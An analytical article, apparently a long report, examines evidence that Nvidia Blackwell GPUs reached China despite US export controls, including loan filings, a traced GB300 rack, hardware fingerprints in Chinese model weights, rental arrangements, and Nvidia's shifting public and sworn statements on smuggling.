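Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-center supplier, offered AI servers as collateral for bank loans and submitted redacted invoices to a credit agency. Most of the invoices described the servers only in general terms, but Bloomberg saw two more detailed ones from May and June 2025. The 300 servers were worth $92 million and would hold 2,400 GPUs at eight each. An invoice is better evidence of a sale than a tender, although a borrower could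 forge one to get a loan.

Century Litong and Sharetronic's joint venture Guangzhou Fcloud were both official Nvidia cloud partners. Nvidia had therefore at least partly vetted several of the companies whose purchases later raised suspicion.

### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell systems at the same Yangtze River Delta complex, the first evidence of Blackwell chips there. The Business Times carries the article as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Exporters have always needed a license to send Blackwell data-center hardware to China, so there is no older, legal version that these chips could be mistaken for.

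One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. A GB300 rack costs roughly $4 million outside China, so Shuoyao may have pledged other assets, or the bank may have valued the rack at a much higher Chinese price.

The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent company in Tokyo. Kezhan described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, or 256 GPUs if each server held eight, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The loan came before the US eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, so these chips almost certainly had no license either.

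Shuoyao's filing included a serial number, which allowed others to trace the rack:

1. Shuoyao's lender submitted documents to Chinese regulators in November 2026 that described the rack and gave its number.
2. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined at first to name the original buyer, citing company policy.
3. Three days after the report, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report.

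It is unclear how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Many cars weigh at least as much, and shipping companies routinely move them in containers, although Jensen Huang once claimed that systems like the GB300 were too big to smuggle.

Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report from the same day, is more cautious, saying that Gigabyte is still investigating whether the rack in China is the one it shipped to Malaysia. Both accounts can be true if Gigabyte has found the number in its sales records but has not confirmed where the rack is now. A dishonest borrower could, for example, copy the number from a rack in Malaysia and pledge equipment it didn't have. This seems unlikely, since a bank lending $14 million would normally want to see the collateral,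 but nobody appears to have published a photograph or an independent inspection of the rack.

The Malaysian customer could help resolve this by showing Gigabyte the rack. Gigabyte has not named the customer and declined to say whether it was Megaspeed. If it was, the shipment came months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Gigabyte believes it later sent the same customer small quantities of additional equipment, and said it would stop at once if the customer had broken their agreement.

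Gigabyte says the rack should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it doesn't know how the rack got there. The company requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and says it also told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. As of November 30, neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

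EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had a license for the shipment. It is unclear which government issued it. Taiwan has its own export permits for sensitive technology, and a Malaysian-owned buyer did not need a US license in late 2025. If the license was American, the Commerce Department should know who the customer was and where the racks were supposed to stay. Neither a Taiwanese nor a US license would have allowed anyone to send the racks on to Shanghai.

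### How the records compare with Lava's scan

Loan filings and contracts can identify the buyer and the site, which Lava's readings could not. They are weaker evidence that the hardware exists and works, because they describe a machine but contain no readings from it.

| Evidence | Hardware | Who had it | Where | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava's scan | 32 B300s | Unknown | On a China Telecom network | The chips may be outside China |
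| C4ADS's trade records | 50 GPU shipments | Recipients in Hong Kong and mainland China | En route | Descriptions and codes can be wrong |
| Century Litong's leases | Up to 512 servers | Century Litong | Mostly Shanghai | They may hold older, legal chips |
| Kezhan's filing | 32 H200 servers and a GB200 server | Kezhan | Shanghai | No published trace to a manufacturer |
| Shuoyao's filing | A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs | Shuoyao | Shanghai | No published inspection |

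The Shuoyao filing is the strongest public evidence that Blackwell Ultra chips are in mainland China. If the rack were elsewhere, either the borrower or the lender would have to be wrong about the location of an asset worth millions of dollars. The evidence on Lava's chips is weaker because they could be in Frankfurt even if no one has made a mistake.

Lava's finding could become as strong if someone matched its GPU identifiers to a sale. Gigabyte took only three days to trace the serial number in the loan filing to a Malaysian customer.

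A loan filing exists only if the owner borrows against the hardware, so a company that pays cash and runs a good firewall would not appear in the filings or in Lava's scan. Borrowers in Shanghai now know that reporters check serial numbers, so future filings may describe a GB300 rack only as "computing equipment".

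## Signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models

Six recent Chinese AI models contain numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on November 12, 2026, found them in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the nonprofit and wrote the study. The developers let anyone download the numbers that make up each model, so other researchers can repeat the analysis much more easily than they could repeat Lava's scan.

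### How a GPU leaves a trace

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each weight needs a random starting value. PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, calculates these values from a number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same values, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A GPU divides this job among hundreds of thousands of parallel workers, called threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed, and the threads take turns filling in the weights. The number of threads therefore affects where each number ends up. In this simplified example, thread A's list is A1, A2, A3 and so on:

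| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows differ from the fourth weight on. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) gives the counts for real chips. For a large enough job, a GPU uses 2,048 threads per streaming multiprocessor, or arithmetic unit.

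| Chips | Streaming multiprocessors | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 (server version), H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The three chips in the first row are from the older Hopper generation. A Hopper trace is weak evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could once buy the H800 legally and it has the same count as the restricted H100. Blackwell chips have different counts from all three.

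Training changes most of the weights, but a few, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training text, keep almost exactly their starting values. The rest keep a faint statistical relationship to where they started. *SeedPrints*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, independently found that biases caused by a model's seed remain detectable throughout training, though its method examines the model's predictions and doesn't identify chips.

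Unemployment Labs looked for the trace as follows:

1. It tried many seeds and thread counts, and calculated the starting weights that each combination would produce.
2. It picked the combination that best matched the surviving pattern in the published weights.
3. It tested that combination, without adjusting it, on other weights that it had left out of the search.
4. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, it also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips.

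### The models

The table lists the six models and the study's estimates of how many GPUs it took to train them.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated GPUs (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
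| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models probably came from five large training runs.

Earlier models from all four companies have Hopper traces. Ant Group seems to have switched between August and October 2026, since its Ling-3.0-flash still matches Hopper. Moonshot's intermediate model, Kimi K2.7-Code, combines old Hopper weights with a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part while training the model further on newer chips.

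Other Chinese developers show no sign of a switch to Blackwell. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 on specialized AI chips, and the study found no trace of Nvidia chips in it.

### Other explanations for the traces

Chance is a very poor explanation for the matches. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some would match fairly well by luck. The study measures each match in sigma, or how far it stands above ordinary random variation. By its estimate, the best lucky match would reach about 8 sigma. The best matches in the six models reach between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

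The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on the GB200. Twenty-four correct answers alone are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent, so the sigma values are better evidence.

A more serious alternative is the MI300X, a data-center chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. It produces the same layouts as Blackwell when an operator sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. The study distinguished the two manufacturers' chips by small differences in how they do one calculation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Nvidia and AMD results differed in 377 values. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none.

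This test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD chips very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The MI300X also needs a license for export to China, so a developer that used it would face the same question about how it got restricted chips.

Creating a model's starting weights on Blackwell chips does not prove that the model was trained on them. Creating the weights takes far less computing than months of training, so a developer could have rented a few Blackwell servers for an afternoon, created the weights there and trained on older chips. But developers normally create the weights on the machines that will do the training, and these four had no obvious reason to do otherwise. The models were probably trained on the restricted chips, although Owen notes that TechCrunch went further than the study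 in saying so.

### How many chips the training took

The study's GPU estimates start from a common rule of thumb:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, has 37 billion of them and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 35 percent of that rate, the study's assumption, 2,048 H800s would need about 54 days. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, and the study's own calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 H800s.

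The estimates for the newer models have wide ranges and are much less certain, and Unemployment Labs says it isn't confident in them. If a run took twice as long as the study assumed, half as many GPUs would have been enough.

The study estimates that buying the hardware for the five runs would cost more than half a billion dollars, at about $70,000 per GPU. Renting costs far less. For example, 2,500 GPUs for 75 days at $4 per GPU-hour would cost $18 million. The study also suggests that the four companies have probably spent billions on restricted GPUs, but this depends on how they got access to them.

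### The DeepSeek reports

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, six unnamed sources described DeepSeek's part in the scheme, which involved "several thousand" GPUs and worked like this:

1. Shell companies bought Nvidia servers and installed them in a working data center in Southeast Asia.
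2. Contractors for the server manufacturers inspected the site and confirmed that it complied with the export rules.
3. Smugglers then took the data center apart and sent the servers to China in suitcases.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes the same route but puts the data centers in "unspecified countries". The suitcases can't have held complete servers, since an eight-GPU Blackwell server weighs well over 100 kilograms. Smugglers could have carried the GPUs and other parts separately. To get 3,000 GPUs, they would have had to take apart 375 servers, which is a lot of work but feasible for an organized group.

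Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its manufacturing partners, and had received no tips about them. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware. The statement covers only what Nvidia knew, and a scheme designed to pass the manufacturers' inspections would have left it little evidence.

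The idea has since become less far-fetched. In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly prepared dummy servers for a US government inspection in the same month that Nvidia replied. The Information's sources described a different trick, in which real servers passed the inspection and were then moved elsewhere. The Super Micro case has no known connection to DeepSeek, but it suggests that chip smugglers do use elaborate tricks to fool inspectors.

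In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). gentic.news' *AI Power Shift* adds that the chips were allegedly in a data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. If these claims are true, someone almost certainly broke US law. But the official was unnamed, published no evidence, and may have relied on some of the same sources as The Information.

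DeepSeek released its V4 models two months later, and both have traces of Blackwell chips. The study's best estimates are that the two models needed 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs in total, which fits "several thousand". This match is weak evidence, because the full ranges add up to anywhere from 1,000 to 10,500. The traces strongly support the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, but the claims about the dismantled data centers and the site in Inner Mongolia still depend on unnamed sources.

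### INF Tech's rented chips in Jakarta

A Chinese company could also use thousands of Blackwell chips without importing any. INF Tech, the Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 of them in Jakarta, develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the deal worked:

1. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers.
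2. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications carrier.
3. With INF Tech's contract signed, Indosat bought 32 GB200 racks from Aivres for about $100 million. At 72 chips per rack, that was 2,304 GPUs, or about $43,000 each.
4. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025, and INF Tech could use them from China.

Lawyers considered this legal. Indosat did not need a US license at the time to buy the racks for use in Indonesia, and the Commerce Department had long held that its rules did not cover remote rental. None of Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan University was on the US Entity List. Fudan sent representatives to the negotiations, and INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, heads an AI institute there.

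The purpose of the computing could still have mattered, because the department warned in May 2025 that sellers might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train AI for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. INF Tech says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said customers from the United States and China go through the same checks.

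Aivres doesn't publish its ownership, but some people claim that Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, owns part of it. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments. Tom's Hardware said the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced, would have blocked the deal.

### What changed in November 2026

On November 7, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The limit would affect a neocloud that mainly serves Chinese customers. It might not have affected the Jakarta deal, because Indosat earns most of its money from Indonesian phone customers. A provider with 10,000 B300s could also rent 4,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within the limit, if it charged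 everyone the same price.

The federal rule that took effect on November 19 sets its threshold by computing power instead of revenue, so a large provider has no such advantage. INF Tech's 2,304 GPUs have a combined processing performance of about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold of 12 million. Even the 500 or so GPUs behind MiniMax-M3 would total about 18 million. Each of the five training runs would therefore probably need a license if a developer repeated it at a foreign data center today.

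Existing data centers that miss the mid-February deadline for a license will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat to operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips, but less so to those that already have all they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

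The rule had effects within days. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Tencent said the next generations of its AI model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for new data centers. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

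Chinese companies can still rent GPUs lawfully by staying below the threshold or using the exemption for commercial recommender systems, although the same GPUs can train a chatbot and an outsider would struggle to tell which they were being used for. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This requires no export license because the chips never leave the country.

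### Rented or smuggled?

All five training runs took place before the new rule, when overseas rental was common. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this overseas capacity would equal about one million H100s by the end of 2026. The study's best estimates are that the five runs used 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to perhaps 15,000 to 23,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the projected capacity. Chinese developers could have rented everything they needed even if much less capacity was available when the runs began.

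In some cases, the type of chip hints slightly at whether it was smuggled or rented. The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers to GB200 racks because the servers are easier to move. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the chips in those servers, while the other four models match chips that Nvidia mostly sells in racks, so rental is a little more likely for those four. This is weak evidence, however, because Shanghai Shuoyao's loan filing suggests that at least one GB300 rack did reach China.

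White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Moonshot probably broke no US export rule if it rented the chips from a Thai company that owned them, but if a Moonshot subsidiary bought them, the sale needed a license even though the chips stayed in Thailand. It is unclear where MiniMax and Ant Group got their computing power.

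The traces are strong evidence that four Chinese companies used Blackwell chips, but they can't show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. Counting these GPUs as smuggled would require further evidence, such as a rental contract or a serial number.

A Blackwell trace in a model that a Chinese company starts training after February 2027 would be more suspicious, because lawful rental on that scale will usually require a license. But developers now know they can avoid leaving the trace by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, so that the weights don't contain a GPU's thread count.

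## What Nvidia has said about smuggling

Nvidia mocked reports of chip smuggling, then admitted under oath in the Senate 19 months later that it happens. Six weeks before that admission, the company had called smuggling "a drop in the bucket." The two statements are consistent, since smuggling could be happening on a small scale.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Under oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A spokesperson | Stories of smuggled chips are "tall tales" | No |
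| May 2025 | Jensen Huang, chief executive | There is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | No |
| July 2025 | A spokesperson | Data centers built from smuggled products are "a losing proposition" | No |
| December 2025 | A spokesperson | Megaspeed's GPUs "are where they are supposed to be" | No |
| June 2026 | Jensen Huang | Data centers built on smuggled chips are a "dead end" | No |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | Smuggling is "a drop in the bucket" | No |
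| December 1, 2026 | Jensen Huang, to House committees | He doesn't deny that smuggling has occurred | Yes |
| December 3, 2026 | Jensen Huang, to a Senate committee | Computers with Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled" | Yes |

### The denials of 2025

Nvidia made the "tall tales" remark in reply to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had called for tighter chip controls and more enforcement against smuggling networks, and had mentioned smugglers who used a fake pregnancy and a load of live lobsters. Fortune quotes the Nvidia spokesperson as ridiculing the idea that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" are smuggled that way.

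Both incidents happened. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 over a shipment of 70 high-end "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters. In the other case, a woman tried to enter China with 202 processors under a prosthetic belly, but the processors were Intel's. Neither incident involved a large AI server, so the spokesperson had a point about size. But Anthropic had also described networks that move chips through countries with laxer rules, which the spokesperson did not address in the joke about lobsters.

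Huang made a similar argument about size the same month, saying that Grace Blackwell servers (the GB200 family) cannot "fit in pockets", according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA’s CEO Claims There’s No Evidence of AI Chips Going Into China*. But smugglers can move large servers through freight companies, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did that same spring.

US authorities also asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud. It is unclear whether the request came before Huang spoke of "no evidence" or whether he knew about it. The request doesn't prove diversion, but if Huang knew about it when he spoke, he had good reason to be more careful.

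Huang repeated the denial in November 2025. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites a Bloomberg video from November 20 titled "Nvidia CEO Huang Says There's No Diversion of Chips Overseas". The day before, federal agents had made the arrests over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand.

In December 2025 Nvidia called a report about smuggled chips at DeepSeek "far-fetched". It also defended Megaspeed. In *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia had repeatedly visited the company's sites, found "no evidence of diversion" and would continue its spot checks. In the quoted remarks about the visits, the spokesperson didn't mention that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list six months earlier. Every sentence may have been accurate, but a reader would have concluded that Nvidia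 had no serious concerns about Megaspeed.

Nvidia said more in private. Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that the company had cut Megaspeed off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lawyer also said that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, was "not as important" there as she claimed.

### "A drop in the bucket"

It is unclear who at Nvidia made the October remark, or to whom. The Tom's Hardware headline attributes it to the company and puts "a drop in the bucket" in quotation marks but not "non-factor", which may be a paraphrase. The article is about Lava's 32 chips, but the headline applies both phrases to chip smuggling in general.

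The 32 chips are a tiny fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. To say the same of all smuggled chips, Nvidia would need an estimate of the total, and it doesn't appear to have published one.

Nvidia may have been comparing smuggling with its own worldwide sales, the measure investors care about. Nearly any plausible amount of smuggling would look small next to those sales. US officials care more about how much computing power China has. Export controls are meant to limit that, so the same smuggled chips make up a much larger share of it. They can make up an even larger share of a single developer's computing power. For example, a few thousand Blackwell GPUs are a trivial order for Nvidia but were probably enough to train DeepSeek's V4 models.

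In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had entered China illegally. Nvidia responded that data centers built from smuggled products were a losing proposition. DigiTimes noted that the response did not directly address the size of the black market.

### What Huang told Congress

Huang gave his first sworn answers on December 1, 2026, in a closed-door interview with two House committees. The interview lasted more than 11 hours, though some reports called it a hearing. The committees were investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang. He says he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset.

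The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, reports that Huang had seen accounts of smuggling, did not deny that it had occurred, and called it a "complex problem". Committee members asked him many times whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion. He would not answer directly and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

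Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, understood Huang the same way. TechSpot quotes Meeks as saying that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, said Huang had softened his position on legislation against smuggling.

Huang was much less informative about Megaspeed. According to the Republicans, he said he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to it, how Nvidia had vetted it or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", which together average about one every two and a half minutes. The chairmen chose that statistic to embarrass him, and some of the answers may have been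 true. But he had 27 days to prepare, and anyone preparing would have expected questions about Megaspeed. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said* (2026) contrasts these answers with the certainty he had expressed for years.

Two days later, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) contains a partial transcript. Chairman Tim Scott asked whether Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling chips. Huang replied that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He did not say whether Megaspeed or anyone else in particular was responsible, or how many computers were involved.

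Huang then explained why Nvidia can't prevent smuggling alone. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, and there are "sources of leakages" along the way. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

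This description fits most of the court cases, including the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. It fits the Keelung case less well, because one of the defendants was a manager at Nvidia.

Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. His denial does not cover customers Nvidia only suspected, or would have suspected if it had looked harder. It may also not cover buyers who got their chips from a server maker, since Nvidia did not sell to them directly.

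The export regulations set a stricter standard, under which a company can "know" about a diversion if it is aware that one is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided learning the facts. The Senate Banking Committee letter quotes a government warning, apparently about this kind of avoidance, that it can be "an aggravating factor in an enforcement proceeding". Huang's denial could therefore be true even if Nvidia had broken the rules. No US agency has publicly charged Nvidia with doing so.

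### Nvidia's checks on buyers

According to Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, US officials had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers three weeks before the "drop in the bucket" remark. Feith (2026) had testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China. "Vast quantities" is close to the opposite of a drop in the bucket, but it covers remote rental and other legal routes as well as smuggling.

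Nvidia says it screens buyers before they receive anything. Patrick reports in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling* that Nvidia's head for Latin America told a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026 that the company filters out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries. This kind of screening can work, as it did in 2023, when a chipmaker's checks helped stop the $170 million order for a Thai company.

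But screening for unfamiliar buyers misses established ones. Once Megaspeed was an approved partner, a very large order from it was normal business. Site visits have limits too. In the Keelung case, a visit might have confirmed that the rented building existed without revealing where the servers would go next.

The US government is partly responsible for the reliance on these checks. In 2025 it decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required more scrutiny of foreign buyers. A PC Gamer article about the INF Tech deal in Jakarta quotes the view that the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence". This leaves companies to decide how thoroughly to vet buyers, even though they earn money from each sale.

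Nvidia has recently reorganized its export compliance work. Huang told the House committees that its general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and contacts with government. In his Senate testimony, Huang listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes, and the new rule that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence, suggest that Nvidia could have done more earlier. Nvidia can decide which cloud companies get its chips and on what terms, even if it may not be able to control every resale.

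### Are smuggled data centers a dead end?

Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips aren't worth having. Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) reports that a spokesperson, replying to the Financial Times, called data centers made from them a losing proposition "both technically and economically". The spokesperson said data centers need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorized products. Huang made the same point in June 2026 with his "dead end" remark.

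Nvidia won't replace a faulty GPU in a smuggled server under warranty, and its engineers won't help the owner when a large cluster runs slowly or keeps crashing. The owner may also have trouble getting spare parts and some firmware updates. But Nvidia's drivers, its CUDA programming software and DCGM Exporter are free to download, as is much of the other software for training and running AI models.

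Failure rates give a rough idea of how many GPUs an owner without a warranty would have to replace. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. That is roughly one fault per 80 GPUs over that period, or about 8 percent a year. If every fault destroyed a GPU, the owner of ten eight-GPU servers would lose six or seven GPUs a year, which one spare server could replace. At the same rate, the operator of Lava's 32 chips would lose two or three a year. Many faults only require a restart, so the real losses might be lower, although newer and hotter chips could fail more often.

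Chinese owners can also pay other companies for repairs instead of relying on Nvidia's warranty. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialized in repairing Nvidia's advanced AI chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. Some of these chips may have entered China legally before the controls.

The argument is stronger for a GB300 rack than for an eight-GPU server. The rack joins 72 GPUs with thousands of cables and depends on liquid cooling, so a single leak or bad connection can affect many chips. In an eight-GPU server, a technician can replace one faulty GPU module. This may be another reason smugglers reportedly prefer the smaller servers.

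Several pieces of evidence suggest that owners get smuggled systems to work, or expect to:

- Lava's readings, if they are real, came from B300s that were switched on and running Nvidia's monitoring software. But nobody has shown that those chips were smuggled.
- Shanghai Innovation Bank accepted a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan. A lender would be less willing to do so if the rack were likely to become useless without Nvidia's help.
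- Company-1 kept ordering Super Micro servers through 2024 and 2025. If many of these went to China, as prosecutors allege, the customers there presumably found the first ones useful.

The Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models are weaker evidence here, because the developers may have rented the chips from foreign data centers with full support from Nvidia.

Nvidia is probably right that a smuggled data center is more expensive and less reliable than an authorized one. But for a Chinese company that can't legally buy a B300, a smuggled one can still be better than the alternatives, which are a Chinese chip, an H200 if the US will license it, or a rented GPU abroad.

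### How much Nvidia's word is worth

Nvidia has information that outsiders lack, including its own orders, its partners' files and requests from investigators. It doesn't automatically see what happens after a server maker sells a system, but it can ask the manufacturer to trace a serial number, as Gigabyte did for the Shanghai rack. Nvidia's reports of "no evidence" of diversion are more informative if it first made this kind of inquiry.

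Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to play smuggling down, since evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for stricter export laws. Republican Senator John Kennedy told reporters in December 2025 that Huang was not an "objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, according to Fortune (2025). In the House interview, Huang said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. He may believe this, but Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the sales.

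Nvidia's critics also have a stake in the issue. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips, and several of the senators who questioned Huang were promoting their own export bills.

The December admission deserves more trust than Nvidia's earlier denials because it went against the company's interest. But it did Nvidia little harm by then, since a flat denial would have persuaded few people after Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia hardware and Bloomberg had reported the rack in Shanghai. The admission adds little to what the guilty pleas had already established. Huang's written testimony contains no estimate of the amount, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the October claim.

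Lying under oath can bring up to five years in prison for perjury, and a knowingly false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath. Most remarks to journalists carry no comparable risk, though a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors. The risk of prosecution probably helps explain why Huang stopped saying there was no evidence. It may also explain some of the 260 answers in which he said he did not know or recall, because prosecutors would struggle to prove such an answer false.

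Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, accused Huang at the hearing of lying about smuggling. The 2025 denials were wrong or at least badly misleading, but they were lies only if he knew that at the time. Nvidia's internal records could show when he learned of the government's request about Megaspeed and why the company adopted the no-sell list. The Senate has ordered the preservation of records, but that can't recover anything already deleted, and Huang routinely deletes his messages, according to the House chairmen's guide to the transcript.

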